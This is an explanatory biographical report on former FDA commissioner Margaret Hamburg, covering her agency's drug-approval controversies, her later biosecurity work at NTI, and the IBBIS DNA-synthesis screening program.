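|---|---|
| 1996 | 53 |
| 2013 | 27 |
| 2014 | 41 |
| 2016 | 22 |
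| 2018 | 59 |
| 2024 | 50 |

The 1996 figure comes from Xconomy's *FDA's Hamburg Stepping Down With Biopharma Turnaround as Her Legacy*, those for 2013 and 2014 from BioPharm International's *More New Drugs and Faster Approvals*, and the later ones from Craven (2025), in *CDER approved 50 novel drugs in 2024, record number of biosimilars*. A high count in one year is weak evidence of the FDA's speed, because the count also depends on how many promising drugs companies submit. The head of the FDA's new drugs office told BioPharm International that more applications were succeeding on their first review, which is better evidence. By Hamburg's account, average review times for new medical devices also fell by about a third after 2010.

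Some critics thought that approving drugs this quickly compromised safety. Almost half of the new drugs approved in 2014 had gone through some form of expedited review, and early results from small trials often look better than later ones. Hamburg argued that the FDA had kept its standards and saved time through earlier advice and better trial design. Her argument is fair for advice and shorter queues, which need not weaken the evidence, but less convincing where a drug reaches patients after smaller or shorter trials. The number of approvals can't show whether safety suffered, and Hamburg herself had called such counts an intermediate measure in 2009.

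Hamburg was willing to reverse a quick approval, but in the case of the cancer drug Avastin the reversal took more than three years. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008, before she arrived, on early evidence that it slowed the disease. Later trials did not show that it helped women live longer. In November 2011 Hamburg personally revoked the approval for that use, despite heavy lobbying by the drug's maker, Genentech, and pleas from patients who believed it was keeping them alive.

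The agency's treatment of dissenting staff also drew criticism. Several scientists in the device division had complained to Congress that managers pressed them to approve unsafe products, and the FDA secretly monitored their computers, capturing messages to congressional staff. Officials said they were investigating leaks of confidential company information. The monitoring was hard to reconcile with Hamburg and Sharfstein's promise of a culture that "respects alternative viewpoints".

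Republicans in Congress thought the agency was too slow. They were pushing for faster approvals when she resigned, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Chief Margaret Hamburg Announces Departure Plans* (2015).

### Emergency contraception

In 2011 anyone under 17 needed a prescription for Plan B One-Step, a pill that can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it soon after sex. Its maker asked the FDA to remove the age limit. The agency's scientists concluded that younger teenagers could use the pill safely and without a doctor's help, and Hamburg agreed. On December 7, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled her. Sebelius argued that the maker's studies did not cover the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some only 11.

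Hamburg complied but said publicly that the evidence supported approval. Her supporters thought Sebelius's decision was political, as it came less than a year before a presidential election. Sebelius had the legal authority to intervene, and there was a lack of data on 11-year-olds. But the FDA doesn't normally demand separate studies of such a small group of users, and other drugs sold without a prescription are far more dangerous in an overdose.

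In April 2013, Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the secretary's reasoning and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. He called the secretary's action "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". Hamburg was the named defendant in the case, *Tummino v. Hamburg*, and lost, although the ruling supported her own judgment. The government appealed and offered to lower the age limit to 15, then dropped the appeal. In June 2013 the FDA approved Plan B One-Step for sale without a prescription or an age limit.

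### The meningitis outbreak

In the fall of 2012, patients who had received steroid injections, mostly for back pain, began to develop fungal meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain and spinal cord. The injections came from the New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts. The CDC eventually counted 753 people in 20 states with meningitis or other infections, and 64 of them died.

Compounding pharmacies traditionally mix a drug for one patient at a time, for example by leaving out an ingredient the patient is allergic to. States license them, and they don't need FDA approval for each product. The New England company operated more like a factory and had shipped thousands of vials around the country.

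At a House hearing that November, Republicans asked Hamburg why the FDA had not stopped it. The agency had first inspected the company in 2002 and sent it a warning letter in 2006, but did not carry out a promised follow-up inspection even as complaints continued. A 2013 report by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican staff argued that the FDA already had enough power to act.

Hamburg said that the agency's powers were unclear and that pharmacies often contested them. Congress had passed a law on compounding in 1997, but the Supreme Court struck down its advertising restrictions in 2002, and lower courts disagreed about whether the rest of the law was still valid. In early 2013, still under the old law, the FDA inspected about 30 compounding pharmacies and found problems at nearly all of them, which suggests that it could have done more before. But some pharmacies resisted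 and inspectors had to obtain warrants, which supports Hamburg's argument. The legal confusion made broad regulation difficult, but it is a weaker excuse for neglecting a company that the FDA had already warned.

The Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013 removed the disputed advertising restrictions from the 1997 law and confirmed the rest. It also created a category called outsourcing facilities, which may make sterile drugs in bulk without individual prescriptions if they register with the FDA, follow factory quality standards and accept FDA inspections. Registration is voluntary, so the agency may still not know about a pharmacy that breaks the rules. The FDA carried out more than 90 inspections of compounding facilities in 2014, and many firms recalled products or stopped making sterile drugs.

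### Zohydro and the opioid epidemic

Prescription painkillers were linked to more than 17,000 American deaths a year by the end of Hamburg's tenure, according to the Sentinel-Tribune's *Outgoing FDA chief saw changes to food safety, tobacco rules*. The approval of Zohydro, a long-acting form of the opioid hydrocodone, angered her critics more than any other. In December 2012 a committee of outside advisers voted 11 to 2 against it, largely because they feared abuse. The FDA, which isn't bound by such votes, approved the drug in October 2013.

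Zohydro's strongest capsule held 50 milligrams of hydrocodone, at least five times as much as a common combination pill. The capsule released the drug slowly, but nothing in the original version stopped someone from crushing it and taking the full dose at once. Attorneys general from more than two dozen states asked the FDA to reconsider. Massachusetts tried to ban the drug, but a federal judge blocked the ban because a state could not override the agency's approval.

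Hamburg argued that Zohydro gave patients with severe, lasting pain another option. Other painkillers containing hydrocodone combined it with acetaminophen, which can damage the liver in high doses. She also thought abuse-deterrent technology was too new to require in every opioid. The day before it approved Zohydro, the FDA had recommended tighter federal controls on the combination pills, and those controls took effect in 2014. That year the agency also approved three opioids with labels describing their abuse-deterrent features, and an injector that lets a family member treat an overdose with naloxone.

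Hamburg based her case on the benefit to patients who took the drug as directed, while the advisers also considered everyone else who might get hold of it. During an epidemic of misuse, the advisers' broader view seems closer to the public health approach that Hamburg had promised in 2009. Andrew Kolodny, an addiction specialist who led Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, went much further. "Her administration consistently put the interests of the drug companies ahead of public health," he said when she resigned, according to Chain Drug Review. Avastin and the tobacco cases are hard to reconcile with "consistently", but on Zohydro the FDA did side with the manufacturer against its own advisers.

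### Resignation

Hamburg announced on February 5, 2015, that she would step down. Business Standard reported that she told Reuters the job was "24/7" and that she had held it for a long time. She had served longer than her three predecessors combined. The agency's annual budget had grown from about $2.7 billion to almost $4.5 billion, with much of the increase coming from industry fees. The FDA's *Margaret A. Hamburg* gives April 6 as her last day. Its chief scientist, Stephen Ostroff, took over as acting commissioner.

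## What has she done since 2015, and what has she said about AI and biology?

After leaving the FDA, Hamburg held advisory posts with no regulatory power. She became foreign secretary of the National Academy of Medicine, whose elected members advise the United States on health. According to The Nature Conservancy's biography of her, the foreign secretary is the academy's senior adviser on international matters and its link to academies of medicine in other countries.

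During those years Hamburg also worked on the rules for editing human genes. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos, a change they could pass on to their own children. In response, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee and chose Hamburg to chair it with Edwin Cameron, a South African judge. In March 2019 the committee called it irresponsible for anyone to go ahead with such births at that time, and asked for a public registry of research on human gene editing. Its final recommendations, in 2021, included a way to report illegal or unsafe work.

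Hamburg became president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, in early 2018 and chair of its board a year later. The society elects its leaders for three years, and they spend the first as president-elect. At the end of her presidency, the society held its 2019 annual meeting in Washington under the theme "Science Transcending Boundaries". In 2022 she received the society's Philip Hauge Abelson Prize for her career in science, medicine and public service.

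Both posts have ended, though some profiles still list them. The Nature Conservancy calls her foreign secretary in a photo caption in its biography of her, but says in the text that she has stepped down.

### Return to NTI and the monkeypox exercise

Hamburg joined NTI's board in 2017. According to NTI, she also became interim head of its biological program, now called NTI | bio, in February 2021. Her predecessor, Beth Cameron, had left to rebuild the White House office for global health security and biodefense, part of the National Security Council. Hamburg had wanted a public health expert at the council since at least 2002.

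A month after she took over, NTI and the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on international security, ran an exercise for senior officials and experts. The scenario began with an unusual strain of monkeypox in the fictional country of Brinia. Monkeypox, now usually called mpox, is a milder relative of smallpox. Participants discussed how governments should respond as the disease spread, and learned only later that terrorists had released a virus engineered in a poorly supervised laboratory. After 18 months, the fictional pandemic had caused more than three billion cases and 270 million deaths.

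The organizers set the fictional attack in May 2022, the month a real monkeypox outbreak began to spread through Europe and North America. Some people online took this as proof that NTI had known about the outbreak or planned it.

The coincidence is striking, but it isn't evidence of foreknowledge, because anyone who wanted a believable pandemic scenario set in the near future had good reason to choose monkeypox. Doctors had known of the disease in humans since 1970, and cases in Africa had risen as fewer people had protection from the old smallpox vaccine. Travelers from Nigeria had brought it to Britain and the United States before 2022.

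The real outbreak also differed from the scenario in important ways. Genetic studies linked it to a strain that had been circulating in Nigeria for years, and existing vaccines gave protection. Far less than 1 percent of patients died, compared with about 9 percent in the exercise. NTI had also published the scenario, including its dates, in November 2021, which a conspirator would be unlikely to do.

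The exercise was useful mainly for making officials think through decisions, much as Dark Winter had been 20 years earlier. Its death toll was an assumption, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is. NTI concluded in its report on the exercise that the world needed a new international body to reduce the dangers from engineered pathogens, according to Science|Business' *How scientists can prevent engineered pandemic*. Hamburg spent much of her time as interim head arguing for such a body.

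### The case for a new biosecurity body

In 2021, Hamburg and Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, published an opinion article in The Hill titled *We must take action to guard against future global biological risks*. President Joe Biden had just ordered US intelligence agencies to look again at whether COVID-19 came from nature or from a laboratory. Hamburg and Yassif took no side on that question and argued that the next catastrophe could come from an accident or an attack, whatever the agencies found.

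They thought the pandemic had increased the danger. Countries were building new laboratories and doing more research on viruses that could cause pandemics. Some of this research is "dual-use", meaning its results can help or harm. Learning what makes a virus spread more easily, for example, may help scientists prepare for it, but could also help someone make a worse one. Terrorists had also seen from COVID-19 how much disruption a contagious disease can cause, and the techniques for altering organisms were getting easier to use.

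Hamburg and Yassif thought no one was clearly in charge of this problem. The WHO has to deal with every kind of disease, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a treaty between states. Both do useful work on new biological risks, but those risks aren't the top priority for either. National governments weren't filling the gap either. Fewer than 5 percent of countries oversaw dual-use research, according to the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' preparedness. NTI, which was proposing to fill the gap, leads the index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so it helped produce the main figure used to show that the gap existed.

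Hamburg and Yassif developed the proposal in an article for the journal *Science and Diplomacy*, written with their NTI colleague Hayley Severance and the lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo. They called the new body the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, or IBBIS. As NTI summarizes the plan, IBBIS would work with the people who can influence research at each stage:

- funders, who could apply biosecurity standards before they pay for a project
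- universities and companies, which could supervise risky work in their own laboratories
- publishers, who could update their rules on papers containing information that someone might misuse
- governments, which could reward or require good practice

This plan was much more concrete than the appeal to scientists in Hamburg's 2002 essay. Its main weakness is that IBBIS can't force anyone to comply. Careful laboratories and companies are the most likely to adopt voluntary standards and the least likely to cause a disaster. Hamburg and her co-authors partly allowed for this by including proposals for governments. A government can also require a safeguard more easily once someone has shown that it works and doesn't cost much.

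Hamburg wanted a second international mechanism, to find out where an outbreak came from. The WHO investigates natural outbreaks, and the UN secretary-general can investigate alleged biological attacks, but it may be unclear at first which has happened. In an interview with Mueller (2022), in *Enhancing Global Health Security and Preparing for the Next Pandemic*, Hamburg described a "Joint Assessment Mechanism", a multinational team that could move quickly in such cases. She and Yassif had suggested in The Hill that a system like this might have made the origin of COVID-19 easier to trace. That would depend on the country concerned letting the team in and sharing its data, and they did not explain what would happen if it refused.

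### What IBBIS has done

NTI hoped to set up IBBIS by the end of 2022, but IBBIS was founded in 2023, as a Swiss nonprofit. NTI launched it in 2024 with headquarters in Geneva. Its executive director is Piers Millett. It focused first on the sale of made-to-order DNA, which was one part of the larger plan.

Researchers can order DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, and the company makes and ships it. This saves laboratories a lot of time, but it also carries a risk, because scientists have known for more than 20 years how to rebuild some viruses from pieces of DNA. A company can reduce the risk by comparing each order with a database of dangerous sequences. If the software finds a match, staff can check who the customer is and why they want the DNA before deciding whether to send it.

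Many large companies already do this voluntarily. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists reasons others don't, including the cost of the software and the difficulty of fitting it into their existing business and making it work across countries. Another problem is that benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, so there may be no outside company to check the order.

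NTI responded with a free screening program called the Common Mechanism. NTI and the World Economic Forum brought together experts and companies to advise on it, and work on the prototype was under way while Hamburg ran NTI | bio. She told Mueller that it used one database of risky sequences and another of "benign" ones. The second database helps because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. IBBIS now maintains the program under the name Commec.

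IBBIS released version 2.0 in July 2026. It can check a sequence of 200 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, in less than a second, and can screen pieces as short as 50 base pairs. Short pieces matter because a buyer could try to avoid detection by ordering a dangerous gene in fragments and joining them later. The software wrongly flags fewer than 2 percent of harmless engineered sequences, though someone would have to review each false alarm.

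AI has made screening harder. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI design tools can propose a very different sequence that should fold into much the same shape. A program that looks for known sequences may miss a redesigned toxin. IBBIS took part in a Microsoft-led study of this weakness, and IBBIS reports that Commec now catches more than 97 percent of AI-redesigned proteins. It is still testing the limits of this method with Microsoft and another partner.

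Companies in the United States, the European Union and China, including the large Chinese supplier Dynegene, use Commec. AI developers and safety researchers also use it in tests, because anyone can inspect its code and databases. This is real progress for a proposal that existed only on paper in 2021. But there is no public count of the dangerous orders it has stopped, and a buyer can still look for a company that doesn't screen. IBBIS also acknowledges that it can't make sure users install updates, which matters if AI design tools keep improving.

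In 2026, IBBIS appealed for at least $206,000, warning that it had no money to develop Commec for another year and that the program would go into maintenance mode in November. The starting grant from 2023 had paid for the work until then, and IBBIS had never received a grant specifically for Commec.

Hamburg deserves some credit for IBBIS because she ran NTI | bio and argued publicly for the idea when it needed supporters. Yassif was also central to the proposal and later headed NTI | bio. Tessa Alexanian led the work on Commec from 2024 to 2026, well after the planning stage, when Hamburg had been most involved.

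### Her present roles

As of late 2026, Hamburg's main public post is co-president of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a network of academies from more than 100 countries. The IAP publishes reports, organizes meetings and helps academies advise their governments. Its members re-elected her to its six-member board for 2025–2028.

On January 28, 2026, the board of the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) approved Hamburg and Stephanie Burton, a South African biochemist, as co-presidents (*IAP announces new Co-Presidents*). Hamburg was already a co-president. She and Burton signed the opening message of the network's *Annual Report 2025* (McGrath, Kosti and Koelbl), which describes work on climate and health, science education, research integrity and "emerging technologies". The IAP also re-formed its biosecurity working group in 2025, but the report doesn't describe any role Hamburg played in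 it.

She is also on the global board of The Nature Conservancy, an environmental group, for a term running from February 2019 to October 2028. Since leaving the FDA, she has served on other boards, including those of NTI and Alnylam Pharmaceuticals, which develops drugs to silence particular genes.

Hamburg served under Biden on the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a small group from outside the government that advises the president on how well the intelligence agencies are working. The exact dates are unclear, and biographies are often out of date about this role. A speaker profile from the 2025 Joint Meeting, a conference of physician-scientists, lists her as the board's vice-chair, but her service had almost certainly ended by then. Each president chooses the board's members, and Donald Trump picked Devin Nunes, a former congressman, as the new chair in December 2024 and named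 other members early in 2025. The same profile puts her on the State Department's Foreign Policy Advisory Board, an appointment that may also have ended with the change of president.

### What she has said about AI

Hamburg has said little publicly about AI. Her 2021 article in The Hill argued that biology was becoming easier to misuse, which would fit many later warnings about AI, but it did not mention AI. In her 2022 interview with Mueller, she was enthusiastic about using information technology to learn from "large data sets" in order to monitor medical treatments and develop new ones. She also welcomed digital devices that track people's health outside hospitals. Much of this work now uses AI, but she didn't use the term or discuss its risks in the interview.

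The closest Hamburg comes to discussing AI in the IAP's annual report is the phrase "emerging technologies" in the message she signed with Burton. In 2025 the IAP held a workshop on wildfire models that included AI, and its conference in Cairo that December had a session on responsible AI. Because the IAP is a large organization, these events don't show what Hamburg thinks about AI and biological weapons.

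Hamburg's former colleagues Yassif, Severance, Cameron and Millett signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), which NTI helped to organize. The statement warns that AI could make it easier for people with little expertise to produce a dangerous pathogen, and could help skilled people design one worse than anything in nature. It calls for technical safeguards and better oversight. Hamburg is not on the published list of signatories, but its heading, "Signatories include", suggests that it may be incomplete.

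She is also not among the signatories printed with *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize. The letter asks Congress to make companies screen DNA orders and keep records of them. Its signatories include Yassif, Cameron, NTI's chief executive Christine Wormuth, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that screening would be worthwhile even without AI, but that AI makes it more urgent.

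Neither absence is strong evidence of her views, since people sign such letters partly because someone asks them to. Hamburg had promoted DNA screening years before this letter appeared, so she would probably agree with much of it, but that is a guess.

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group that recommends improvements in US biodefense, added AI to its list of technology priorities in *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense*. The commission wants the government to invest in AI for disease surveillance and for developing medicines, and in safeguards on AI models and DNA screening that can adapt to new threats. The update does not name the commission's members, and it is unclear whether Hamburg was one at the time. Even if she was, a joint recommendation would be weak evidence of her own views on AI.
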